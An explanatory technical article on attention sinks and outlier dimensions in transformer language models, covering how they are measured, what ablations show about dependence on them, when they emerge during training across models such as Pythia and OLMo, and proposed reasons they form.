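# When neural networks come to depend on attention sinks and outlier dimensions during training

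## What are attention sinks and outlier dimensions, and what counts as depending on them?

Attention sinks and outlier dimensions both develop during the training of transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. An attention sink is a token (a word or piece of a word), usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of the network's attention regardless of what the token is. An outlier dimension is a single coordinate, among the hundreds or thousands in the network's internal vectors, whose values stay unusually large in layer after layer. The two often occur together. In many large models, a few coordinates of the sink token's vector reach thousands of times their typical size.

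Researchers came across outlier dimensions and attention sinks while working on different problems. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found that zeroing a handful of parameters could wreck networks that otherwise tolerate heavy pruning. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, coined the term "attention sink" while trying to keep chat models running on text of unlimited length. Much of the interest since then has been practical, because a few enormous values stretch the scale on which a compressed model stores all its numbers, so the small ones round to zero. A survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Attention Sink in Transformers*, covers more than 200 studies and reports sinks in image and multimodal models as well as language models.

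A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. No term in that loss rewards a large coordinate or heavy attention to the first token, and calling outlier dimensions and attention sinks "incidental" means only this. Researchers disagree about whether these structures serve a need anyway. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, describes one camp that treats them as a side effect of the architecture and another that treats them as something the computation relies on.

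### The parts of a transformer that matter here

For each token the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads that vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathcal{F}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1}))$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the token's vector, or hidden state, after layer $\ell$, and $\mathcal{F}_\ell$ is the update that layer $\ell$ adds. The update has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which handles each token separately. Since layers only add, a large value written early stays in the stream until a later layer adds its negative. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. One early feed-forward block writes the enormous values, the blocks in between add amounts a hundred to a thousand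 times smaller to the same coordinates, and a block near the end cancels them.

The position of "Norm" in the formula makes this a pre-norm design: each layer reads a normalized copy of the stream, and the stream itself stays unnormalized. The usual normalization divides the vector by its root mean square (RMS), a measure of its overall size:

$$\mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

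where $d$ is the number of coordinates. Double the whole vector and the next layer reads exactly what it read before. Make just one coordinate enormous, though, and the division shrinks all the others, so that little of the token's own content reaches the next layer. Overall size is therefore nearly free when the network is making predictions. It matters in training, because normalization weakens the learning signal that flows back through a token in proportion to 1/RMS, as *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) emphasizes.

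Attention runs in parallel units called heads. A head turns each token's normalized vector into three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It scores each earlier token by how well that token's key matches the current token's query. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their total. The resulting weights are positive and sum to one, so a head cannot assign zero attention overall. The head outputs the weighted average of the value vectors.

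### A head with 64 tokens and no use for any of them

Suppose an attention head is processing the last token of a 64-token text that contains nothing relevant to the head. If all 64 keys score 0, each token gets 1/64 of the attention, about 1.6%, and the head clutters the residual stream with the average of all 64 value vectors.

Now let one key score 8 and leave the other 63 at 0. Since $e^8 \approx 2981$ and $e^0 = 1$, the favoured token takes

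$$\frac{2981}{2981 + 63} \approx 0.98$$

of the attention, and the other 63 share the remaining 2%. If the favoured token's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is about one fiftieth of the clutter it would otherwise have added. The head has in effect switched itself off, without any off switch in the architecture.

The needed gap in scores grows with the length of the text. In a text of 4,096 tokens, the same score of 8 captures only 42% of the attention.

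Trained models show both ingredients of the example. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token in LLaMA3-8B has a far larger hidden state than the others but much smaller keys and values. Despite its small size, its key gets high attention scores because its direction is close to that of most queries. Xiao and colleagues attribute the first token's role to its visibility. In a model that reads left to right, every later token can attend to the first one, while a token in the middle is available only to those after it.

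### Counting sinks

Gu and colleagues turned the pattern into a number that other researchers have since reused. For each head, average the attention that all tokens in a sequence pay to the first token. If the average exceeds 0.3, the head counts as a sink head. The sink rate is the percentage of heads, across all layers, that pass:

$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{100}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A^{\ell,h}_{i,1} > 0.3\right]$$

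with $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer, and $A^{\ell,h}_{i,1}$ the weight that token $i$ gives to token 1. They fixed the length $T$ at 64 tokens and averaged over 100 sequences. The threshold has no theory behind it, as Gu and colleagues readily concede. They picked 0.3 because it is reasonably strict and the result does not swing much with text length. On ordinary text the rate is 77% for GPT2-XL, 92% for LLaMA2-7B and 99% for LLaMA3-8B. Feeding LLaMA2-7B random tokens only lowers its rate to 90%, which is good evidence that meaning has little to do with it.

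The sink rate counts only heads above a threshold, so with a threshold of 0.3, a hundred heads that each give the first token 29% of their attention have a sink rate of zero. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore reports the plain average, or sink score, which is 0.89 in one early layer of LLaMA-3.2-1B. This is the average share of attention given to the first token, not the share of heads that pass a threshold. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, labels a head by whether it gives the first token at least 30 times a uniform baseline. On Xu's 256-token sequences, that is roughly a tenth of the head's attention, a much lower threshold than 0.3.

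By contrast, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, count a token as a sink only if it receives at least 1,000 times as much total attention as the average token. Each row of attention weights sums to one, so no token can receive more than the sequence length times the average. This test therefore cannot detect a sink in any text shorter than 1,000 tokens. Because these papers use different tests, their percentages are not directly comparable.

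None of the formulas measures whether the token is uninformative, which is the other half of the definition. A head that attends to the first word because that word matters would therefore also pass the 0.3 test. Su and colleagues treat the mismatch between high attention and low information content as the essential property of a sink.

### Large coordinates, and three ways to size them

Definitions of an outlier dimension vary more than definitions of a sink. Kovaleva and colleagues used the weights of the normalization step that ends each layer of BERT. They picked coordinates where both learned parameters, a scale and a bias, lay at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half the layers. *LLM.int8()* (2022), a paper on compressing models to 8-bit numbers, used the hidden states, counting a coordinate as an outlier if it reaches a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter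 of layers and at least 6% of token positions. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, also required that removing the coordinate do at least five times more damage to accuracy on a chosen task. That requirement is sensible for studying the damaging dimensions, but it makes "networks depend on their outlier dimensions" true by definition. If outliers are defined by size alone, whether networks depend on them can be tested.

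A massive activation is narrower, being the value of one coordinate at one token. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the hidden states of that layer. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four values out of some 40,000 qualify. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. The massive values always occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, the carriers in that model, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

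Whether the carriers count as outlier dimensions depends on the model and the criterion. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied a version of the *LLM.int8()* rule to LLaMA2-7B and 13B and found 10 and 25 outlier dimensions. None was a carrier, because the rule requires a coordinate to be large at 6% of tokens and the carriers are huge at only one or two. In GPT2-Medium, however, *From Attention to Activation* (2024) shows that the same coordinates are large at every token and most extreme at the first. Massive activations and outlier dimensions can also differ in what they encode. Massive activations barely vary with the input (the largest in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141), whereas *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) found that a simple cutoff on one outlier dimension could perform a task almost as well as the full fine-tuned model.

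The fixed thresholds also fail in small networks, which show the same shape at lower values. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, simply take the largest coordinate at the sink token, and they separate three quantities that papers on the subject tend to blur. One is the carrier's magnitude, the absolute value of that coordinate. Another is the max-to-median ratio, the largest magnitude in the token's vector divided by the median one. The last is the token's RMS, which belongs to the whole vector. An invented token with 1,000 coordinates, one carrier and 999 equal others, shows how they come apart:

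| | Carrier's magnitude | Every other coordinate | Max-to-median ratio | Token's RMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 300 | 1.0 | 300 | 9.5 |
| Later in training | 240 | 0.5 | 480 | 7.6 |

The carrier and the RMS have both shrunk by a fifth, but the ratio of the carrier to the median has risen by 60%. A paper that plots this ratio would report growth. McClendon and colleagues see the same divergence in real training runs, where the median falls faster than the carrier.

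The carrier also does not always dominate the RMS as it does in the table. When they zeroed the largest coordinate in their own 51-million-parameter model, the sink token's RMS changed by only about 5%, so that coordinate held about a tenth of the vector's squared length and many other large coordinates held the rest.

### What dependence looks like

Ablating part of a network means switching it off and measuring what the network loses. The classic case is BERT-base, a 110-million-parameter model from 2018. BERT reads in both directions and normalizes the stream itself, so it is not a pre-norm model, and the result is mainly of historical interest. Kovaleva and colleagues had found two outlier dimensions in it, 308 and 381. Puccetti and colleagues repeated the ablation by zeroing both learned normalization parameters for each dimension in all 12 layers, 48 parameters in total. They scored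 the model on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

Accuracy was 84.5% with nothing removed, and removing two random coordinates didn't change it. Removing coordinates 308 and 381 together lowered it by about 26 points, to 58.4%. Removing 308 alone lowered it by only 3 points and 381 alone by 11, so testing coordinates one at a time underestimates their combined effect. The vertical stripes in BERT's attention maps, where many tokens attend to the same punctuation mark or special token, also disappeared when the outliers were removed.

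The comparison with the random pair makes this a finding about outliers. We measure a network's dependence on a structure by how much more performance it loses without that structure than without a matched random part. *LLM.int8()* makes the same comparison in models that read left to right: removing at most seven outlier dimensions raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, while removing seven random ones raised it by 0.1%. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among. Lower is better.) The random dimensions match the outliers in number but not in size. Nearly all of this evidence has the same gap, because a mature network may have no other dimension of comparable size to use as a control.

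The replacement value matters just as much. Zero is the common choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is arbitrary, since zero isn't necessarily neutral for the layers downstream. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) divide the damage into deletion, which is the loss of information the part was carrying, and spoofing, which is the disruption caused by a replacement value that later layers never received in training. They searched for the constant that did the least harm to GPT-2-small on a name-completion task. For the median component, that constant did only 11% as much harm as zero, and the other 89% of the harm from zeroing was spoofing.

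Massive activations are an extreme case. When Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed them at one layer of LLaMA2-13B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values had no effect. They then set the massive activations to their average values, and perplexity stayed at 4.88. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, replacing a value with its mean removes what varies between inputs and keeps what is constant. Together, the two experiments show that the model depends heavily on the large constant part of these activations and hardly at all on the part that varies.

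Removing the sink token itself has a similar effect. A model generating text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and keeping only the recent ones saves memory. Xiao and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-13B on a long book. Keeping the last 1,024 tokens gave a perplexity of 5,158, while keeping the first four and the last 1,020 gave 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60. The 64-token example shows why losing the sink does so much damage. Removing the token that scored 8 raises each of the other 63 from 0.03% of the attention to 1.6%, nearly fifty times more. A head that had contributed almost nothing now adds irrelevant information at full strength, and in LLaMA2-7B more than nine in ten heads are sink heads.

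### Four claims, and the experiment each one needs

A statement such as "the model has learned an attention sink" can include four different claims, and people often present evidence for one as evidence for another.

Showing that a structure is **present** only requires running text through one copy of the network, without intervening on it, and computing a sink rate, a ratio or an RMS.

Showing that a network **uses** a sink or outlier dimension requires an ablation with a control, and the result can differ from what the attention pattern suggests. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that handle sound and video, removed heads one at a time and found that heads with similar sink scores had opposite effects. Removing one that gave 70% of its attention to the sink improved the model slightly. In *Identifying and Evaluating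 Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) silenced more than 12% of heads on average across 14 models, choosing them separately for each input, while keeping accuracy on the MMLU exam benchmark within 1% of the original. The size of a head's output predicted whether it was idle better than its attention to the first token did. The same paper cites earlier work showing that use also varies with the text: removing one head in Llama-2-7B matters or not depending on whether the input comes from Wikipedia or GitHub. To find out when a network began using a sink or outlier dimension, researchers have to repeat the ablation on successive checkpoints, the copies of the network saved during training, and not only on the finished model.

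A single finished model cannot show that the **location is settled**, because that is a claim about change over time. Testing it takes checkpoints from one run, to see when the same token or coordinate starts to rank first consistently, and repeat runs from other random starting points, to see whether the architecture fixed the choice in advance. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that two published versions of BERT-base with the same configuration had their outliers in different coordinates. Public checkpoints limit how early in training anyone can look. Xu had a Pythia 1B checkpoint from 2 million tokens into training, but the earliest for OLMo 1B comes after 2 billion tokens and the earliest for OLMoE after 20 billion.

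Showing that removal is **repairable** requires training the model further after the ablation and comparing it with an intact copy that gets the same training. Kovaleva and colleagues ran this test on BERT-base too. Disabling coordinates 308 and 381 after fine-tuning on MNLI lowered accuracy by 27.9 points. Disabling them before the usual four passes of fine-tuning lowered it by only 1.4 points. Both cases used the same pretrained model and the same two coordinates, so a model can lose a lot of accuracy on ablation and still recover easily. Accuracy alone does not show whether BERT recovered by growing large values somewhere else or by learning to work without them.

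## When during training do they appear?

A randomly initialized transformer has no attention sinks or massive activations. Both develop during pretraining, within the first few billion tokens in most of the models researchers have tracked. Gu and colleagues trained small LLaMA-style models on a 5-billion-token sample of the Pile, an open text collection. Each model had ten layers of eight attention heads and about 60 million parameters, not counting word embeddings. Sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000, or after 1 to 2 billion tokens at a million tokens per step. The sink rate kept rising through the 20,000-step run but reached only 18%, compared with 77% to 99% for large, finished models on the same test.

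Much larger models developed attention sinks at nearly the same point. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and published 154 checkpoints of each. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied the 410-million and 6.9-billion-parameter versions. They tracked the sink rate, the length of the first token's vector, and compression, meaning how far a text's hidden states collapse onto a few shared directions. All three appeared around step 1,000 and moved together from then on. Each training step used about 2.1 million tokens, so this is again about 2 billion tokens. EleutherAI saved checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and after that only at every thousandth step, so they would not show whether the large activations came a few hundred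 steps before or after the sinks.

Some consequences of the attention pattern take longer to develop. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a head's attention matrix could temporarily magnify a signal when applied repeatedly, using 13 checkpoints of Pythia 160M and 410M. In many mature sink heads this capacity is unusually low, or "damped". The median across heads showed no damping at 1.1 billion tokens, 14% of its final damping at 2.1 billion, and half at 8.4 billion. In 202 of 213 damped sink heads, the attention pattern formed before the damping or at the same checkpoint.

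### Three models from first checkpoint to last

Xu gives the most detailed record of what follows the onset, based on eight to ten checkpoints from each of three models: Pythia 1B, and OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each token passes through only 8 of the 64 parallel feed-forward blocks in a layer, so the model uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token.

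Xu ran 2,000 sequences of mostly random tokens through every checkpoint and recorded where each head attended from one position near the end. A head counted as a sink head if it passed Xu's threshold of 30 times a uniform share of attention and no other pattern in the screen, such as attention to the previous token, stood out more. The table shows sink heads as a percentage of all heads. The Pythia figure at 21 billion tokens comes from adding up Xu's layer-by-layer counts.

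| Training tokens (billions) | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0 | |
| 6 | 10.9 | | |
| 20–23 | 29.7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 52 | | 0 | |
| 80 | 46.1 | | |
| 104–117 | | 7.4 | 42.2 |
| 264–300 | 57.8 (end) | 70.3 | |
| 419 | | | 50.8 |
| 838 | | | 69.9 |
| 1,350–1,677 | | 80.9 | 71.5 |
| 3,048–3,355 | | 80.9 (end) | 74.2 |
| 5,117 | | | 75.8 (end) |

The share of attention heads that were sink heads rose gradually in Pythia and OLMoE. In OLMo, it was zero at 52 billion tokens, 7.4% at 117 billion and 70.3% at 264 billion, then rose only another eleven percentage points over the next nearly 2.8 trillion tokens. In all three models, every head that became a sink head remained one.

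Xu calls the OLMo jump a phase transition. The rise is steep, at 63 points while the token count grew 2.3-fold. But OLMoE's "gradual" curve also has a steep stretch, from somewhere between 10% and 30% at 41 billion tokens to 42% at 104 billion. How sharp OLMo's rise looks also depends on which checkpoints Xu picked, since the two on either side of it are 70,000 steps apart. According to Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024), the release includes a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps. Measuring those checkpoints could show whether the rise took 5 billion tokens or nearly 150 billion.

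The model card also weakens Xu's conclusion that the mixture-of-experts design smooths OLMoE's curve and lowers its final level. Xu treats OLMo and OLMoE as products of the same corpus, DCLM, but Ai2 trained OLMo 1B on version 1.7 of its own corpus, Dolma. It trained OLMoE on a newer mix, which the release post, Ai2's *OLMoE*, describes as building heavily on DataComp's baseline data, the DCLM collection. Because the models differ in both data and design, comparing their curves cannot separate the effects of the two.

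Xu's other comparison, between Pythia and OLMo, is meant to test the effect of data alone, but it is also confounded. Pythia 1B uses the GPT-NeoX architecture with 8 heads per layer, while OLMo 1B uses the Llama architecture with 16. Xu also acknowledges that each curve comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be chance.

### Do sinks come later than copying heads?

Xu's main claim is about the order in which attention sinks and induction heads form. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, then at the next A the head attends to that B and makes the model more likely to predict it again. Earlier research linked the sudden formation of these heads to a bump in the loss curve and to the model's growing ability to learn from its context. Xu asked whether attention sinks form as part of the same event.

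By Xu's milestones, induction heads form well before attention sinks become widespread. OLMo had three strong induction heads at 23 billion training tokens, but it took 264 billion, about 11 times as many, for half of its heads to become sink heads. OLMoE reached the same milestones at 20 billion and 419 billion tokens, a 21-fold gap.

These milestones are very unequal, though, since one needs 3 heads out of 256 and the other needs 128. The gap is much smaller when comparing first appearances. OLMoE already had its induction heads and nine sink heads at 20 billion tokens, its earliest public checkpoint. Pythia 1B reached three induction heads and 10% sink heads at the same checkpoint. In a side measurement at step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, Xu found a Pythia head with 125 times the baseline attention for induction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw sinks in the sibling models at about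 the same point.

In all three models, attention sinks take far longer to spread than induction heads take to form. Only OLMo, a single training run, clearly shows that sinks also start later. Its third induction head appeared between 10 and 23 billion tokens and its first sink heads between 52 and 117 billion, or after 2 to 12 times as many tokens.

### Which layers get them first

The first sink heads mostly appear in the middle and late layers. Counting layers from 0, Xu found the first 14 sink heads of Pythia 1B in layers 6 to 8 and 10 to 14 of its 16 layers. Layer 4 had no sink heads at 6 billion tokens, but seven of its eight heads were sinks at 21 billion. Layers 0 to 3 still had none at the end of training. OLMoE's first sink heads were in layers 7 to 10, 12 and 13, and layer 2 acquired one only after 2.5 trillion tokens, about halfway through training. *Attention Sinks as Spectral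 Spikes* (2026) reports a similar pattern in new training runs of the Pythia 410M design, where attention to the first token rises sharply in the middle and late layers.

Xu concludes that sinks start in the middle layers of every model and spread outward, reaching the layers near the bottom last. OLMo doesn't fit this pattern well, because its sinks seem to have spread upward from near the bottom. At 117 billion tokens, its 19 sink heads were all in layers 3, 4 and 5, and by 264 billion every layer from 2 upward had some. Xu also writes that OLMo's first sink head appeared in layer 4 at 10 billion tokens, but the layer-by-layer counts are still zero in every layer at 52 billion.

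Layers 0 and 1 never acquired a sink head in any of the three models, but this isn't true of all transformers. Xu attributes the pattern to the architecture, reasoning that switching a head off is of little use until earlier layers have mixed information between tokens. LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B each have 32 layers, so two layers without sinks would cap their sink rates at 30/32, or 94%. Gu and colleagues measured 99% in LLaMA3-8B, and Mistral-7B reaches 97%. LLaMA2-7B stays under the cap at 92%, which fits Xiao and colleagues' observation that heads in its first two layers mostly attend to recent tokens.

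### A growth curve for massive activations

Sink rates are based on the number of heads with sinks, so they don't show how large the activations behind those sinks become. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, measured these activations throughout training in all nine sizes of Pythia. For each layer, they divided the largest value in the hidden states by the median and averaged this ratio over ten text samples. In the finished models, the ratio reaches 83 for Pythia 14M, 2,350 for 1.4B and 3,200 for 12B.

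The resulting curves take two shapes. In the middle layers the ratio climbs ever more slowly and is still climbing when training ends at step 143,000. In the first few and last few layers it shoots up, peaks within the first 60,000 steps (about 126 billion tokens) and then declines. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues fitted both shapes with one formula:

$$f(t) = A\,e^{-\delta x_t}\log(x_t) + K, \qquad x_t = \gamma t + t_0$$

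Here $f(t)$ is the ratio at training step $t$. The logarithm makes the curve rise quickly and then flatten, and the exponential eventually pulls it back down. Each layer of each model gets its own five parameters:

- $A$, the amplitude, stretches the whole curve vertically.
- $\delta$, the decay rate (written $\lambda$ in the original), sets how hard the exponential pulls. With $\delta = 0$ only the logarithm is left and the curve never turns down.
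- $\gamma$, the time scale, converts training steps into the curve's own time $x_t$. A larger $\gamma$ brings everything forward.
- $t_0$, the time offset, is the value of $x_t$ at step 0. If it is below 1, the logarithm starts out negative and the ratio starts below $K$.
- $K$, the baseline, is the level the ratio would approach after unlimited training.

The curve peaks where its slope is zero, which happens when $x_t \log x_t = 1/\delta$. With invented values of $\delta = 0.1$ and $t_0 = 1$, the peak is at $x_t \approx 5.73$. If $\gamma$ is 0.1 per thousand steps, the layer peaks at about step 47,000 and then declines for the rest of training. If $\gamma$ is 0.02, it would peak at about step 236,000, long after Pythia's training stopped, so the recorded part of the curve would only rise. The two shapes may therefore come from the same process running at different speeds.

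The formula fits closely, accounting for 98.4% of the variation in the ratio on average across 188 layers. But a formula with five adjustable parameters can fit many smooth curves, and Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues leave open why the ratio should follow this one. The formula is also weak evidence about what would happen after step 143,000. Their fitting procedure kept $\delta$ above zero, so every fitted curve must eventually turn down, yet they write that the ratio in the middle layers would keep rising if training continued.

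They then tried to predict the parameters from features of a model's design, such as depth, width and number of heads. On held-out layers of the same nine models, the best predictor of $K$ explained 85% of the variation, and the best predictor of $\delta$ explained 66%. For $\gamma$, which most influences when a peak comes, the best predictor explained only 6%, barely better than guessing the average. Architecture therefore predicts how large the ratio ends up much better than when it reaches that size.

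The curve also plots the ratio of the massive activation to the median, so it can rise while the massive activation shrinks, if the median shrinks faster. The median is taken over every coordinate of every token in the layer, so changes in ordinary tokens can move the curve even if the sink token doesn't change. The steady climb in the middle layers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that their massive activations keep growing. The late decline in the outer layers could also come from a rising median rather than shrinking massive activations.

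### Outlier dimensions, in text and image models

Outlier dimensions, which are large at many tokens, also appear early. In *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization*, Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues (2024) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and ran its checkpoints on the same 500,000 tokens of text. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its average magnitude was more than six times the average for that layer's input. Outliers multiplied quickly after they emerged, then their share within a layer fell slowly and levelled off. Because the threshold is relative, however, growth in the ordinary coordinates would also lower the count.

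In the same experiment, the values of an ordinary coordinate scattered around zero in a rough bell curve. In the two outlier coordinates that Nrusimha and colleagues plotted, training had shifted the whole distribution away from zero by a large constant offset, rather than simply widening its range.

Nrusimha and colleagues repeated the measurement on two public models of about 7 billion parameters, Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 7B. Outliers developed early in both, but took longer in OLMo. For other models, the public checkpoints start too late to show the onset. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that at the first public checkpoint of OLMo2-13B, the outlier dimensions already behave as they do in the finished model. Puccetti and colleagues found the same two outlier dimensions at every public checkpoint of a BERT model.

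Kovaleva and colleagues produced the first timeline of this kind in 2021. They had no public BERT checkpoints to work with, so they trained a BERT-medium, with 8 layers and 512 coordinates, on a corpus of books and saved it every 2,000 steps. The learned scales and biases of the normalization steps stayed near their starting values until about step 50,000. Then some began to drift apart, at roughly the same time as the training loss began to fall. By the end, one coordinate, number 417, met their definition of an outlier, whereas the published BERT-medium has two. Kovaleva and colleagues asked whether the drift and the falling loss were causally connected but did not test it. Their model has an older design, and they tracked weights while the later studies track activations, so the timing they found is a weak guide to current language models.

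Vision transformers also have large activations, which tend to fall on a few background patches, much as they fall on the first token in language models. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in models that generate images by removing noise step by step. Their massive activations occupy a few fixed coordinates, such as number 810 in Stable Diffusion 3, but appear at every patch, so no single patch acts as a sink token. In DiT-XL, a standard model of this type, they emerge early in training. This is the same order of events as in language models, though "early" here can't be compared with a count of text tokens.

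### Why the dates differ a hundredfold

In reports on language models, attention sinks first appear after about 1 billion to about 100 billion training tokens. The table lists these onsets in three units. Ranges run from the last point without sinks to the first point with them.

| Model | Source | Tokens (billions) | Steps | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-style, 60M | Gu and colleagues | 1–2 | 1,000–2,000 | 5–10% |
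| Pythia 410M and 6.9B | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | about 2 | about 1,000 | 0.7% |
| Pythia 1B | Xu | 1.1–6.3 | 512–3,000 | 0.4–2.1% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | Xu | 20 or earlier | 5,000 or earlier | 0.4% or earlier |
| OLMo 1B | Xu | 52–117 | 25,000–56,000 | 1.7–3.8% |

Which models develop attention sinks earliest depends on the unit of measurement. The 60-million-parameter models of Gu and colleagues are among the earliest when measured in tokens but the latest as a share of the training run, because their training was so short.

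Differences in what counts as an onset can be just as large. In Pythia 1B, 10% of heads were sink heads at 6 billion tokens and 50% at 300 billion, so the reported date could vary by a factor of 50 depending on the threshold. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* instead dates each head's onset to the point where it reaches half its own final value. To test for sinks, Gu and colleagues average a head's attention over a passage of ordinary text, while Xu looks at a single position in mostly random text. Xu's screen also leaves out any head with a stronger preference for something else, so a sink that grows slowly in such a head would show up late.

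Widely spaced checkpoints explain some of the remaining differences. Xu's range for Pythia 1B is wide enough to include 2 billion tokens, the figure found for other Pythia models, so those results are consistent. For OLMoE, 20 billion tokens is only an upper limit, because nine heads were already sinks by then and Ai2 published no earlier checkpoints.

The delay in OLMo 1B is harder to dismiss, because the same author used the same test on both models and found 14 sink heads in Pythia 1B at 6.3 billion tokens but none in OLMo 1B at 52 billion, at least eight times later. A gap like that between two single runs could be chance, but Nrusimha and colleagues, using a different measure on two larger models, also found that OLMo developed its outliers later than Pythia, which makes chance less likely. The families differ in corpus, attention layer details and normalization (OLMo 7B normalizes without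 learned scales or biases). The learning rate may also contribute, since Gu and colleagues found that a lower one delays sinks. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time in a model of this size to see which affects when sinks appear.

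## Why does training drive sinks and large activations up together?

In the Pythia models, attention sinks and large first-token vectors emerge at about the same training step. The timing suggests that one causes the other, and researchers have evidence for both directions. A large activation makes it easier for many heads to attend to the same token. Heavy attention to one token enlarges the gradients that reach it, and a large activation shrinks those gradients. These effects don't explain why a head would start attending to an uninformative token.

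### What a head gains from a sink

As in the 64-token example, a sink lets a head switch off. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the BOS token, which marks the beginning of a sequence. In the paper's example, the BOS token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head adds a lot after an apostrophe and very little elsewhere.

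For some tasks, a softmax head can output zero only by forming an attention sink. Ran-Milo (2026) proved this in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* for a task modelled on heads like the one in Gemma. The model must output the average of all tokens so far except BOS when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else.

At positions where the head should output zero, it has to put nearly all its attention on the BOS token, whose content it never needs to output. If it put some attention on ordinary tokens instead, their value vectors would have to be close to zero, but those same vectors must carry the tokens' content when the trigger arrives.

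The proof covers any single-layer, attention-only model that gets the task nearly right, however it was trained. For deeper models, it guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. The proof relies on softmax making the attention weights sum to one, and Ran-Milo shows that a version of attention without that constraint can solve the task with no sink. The theorem doesn't establish how many heads in a real language model have to perform such a task, and it doesn't require a large activation anywhere.

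### Less blending of tokens across layers

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also help the network as a whole. Each attention head adds a blend of other tokens' value vectors to a token's residual stream. After many layers, the tokens' vectors can become so similar that later layers can't easily distinguish them, a problem the researchers call over-mixing. A head that attends to a sink slows the blending because it adds little from the other tokens.

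To make the argument precise, they bound how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can alter token $j$ after $L$ layers. The change can take many paths, and in each layer it either moves to a later token or stays where it is:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}}\right\| \;\le\; C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j}\; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$$

Here $C$ limits how much any layer can magnify a change. The factor $\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$ is the attention weight of the step taken in layer $\ell$, summed over heads, with an added term when the path stays at the same position. The weights multiply along a path, so a sink's effect compounds. Two steps with weights of 0.2 contribute $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. If a sink takes 90% of the attention and each weight falls to 0.02, the same path contributes 0.0004, a hundred times less.

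One experiment tested the idea on Gemma 7B by changing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking how far the other tokens' vectors moved in each layer. The change spread much further without the BOS token. Leaving out that token removes the sink, but it may also give the model an unfamiliar kind of input, so some of the extra spread could come from general disruption.

The bound also suggests that longer texts and larger models should produce stronger sinks. To test the effect of length, Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying the length of the training texts but not the number of tokens per step. Sinks were almost absent at a length of 128 tokens and became much more common as the length grew, though all the models reached similar losses. To test the effect of size, they compared Llama 3.1 models that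 were already trained. They counted a head as a sink head only if it gave the first token more than 80% of its attention, a much stricter threshold than the usual 30%. The sink rate was 46% for the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% for 70 billion and 78% for 405 billion.

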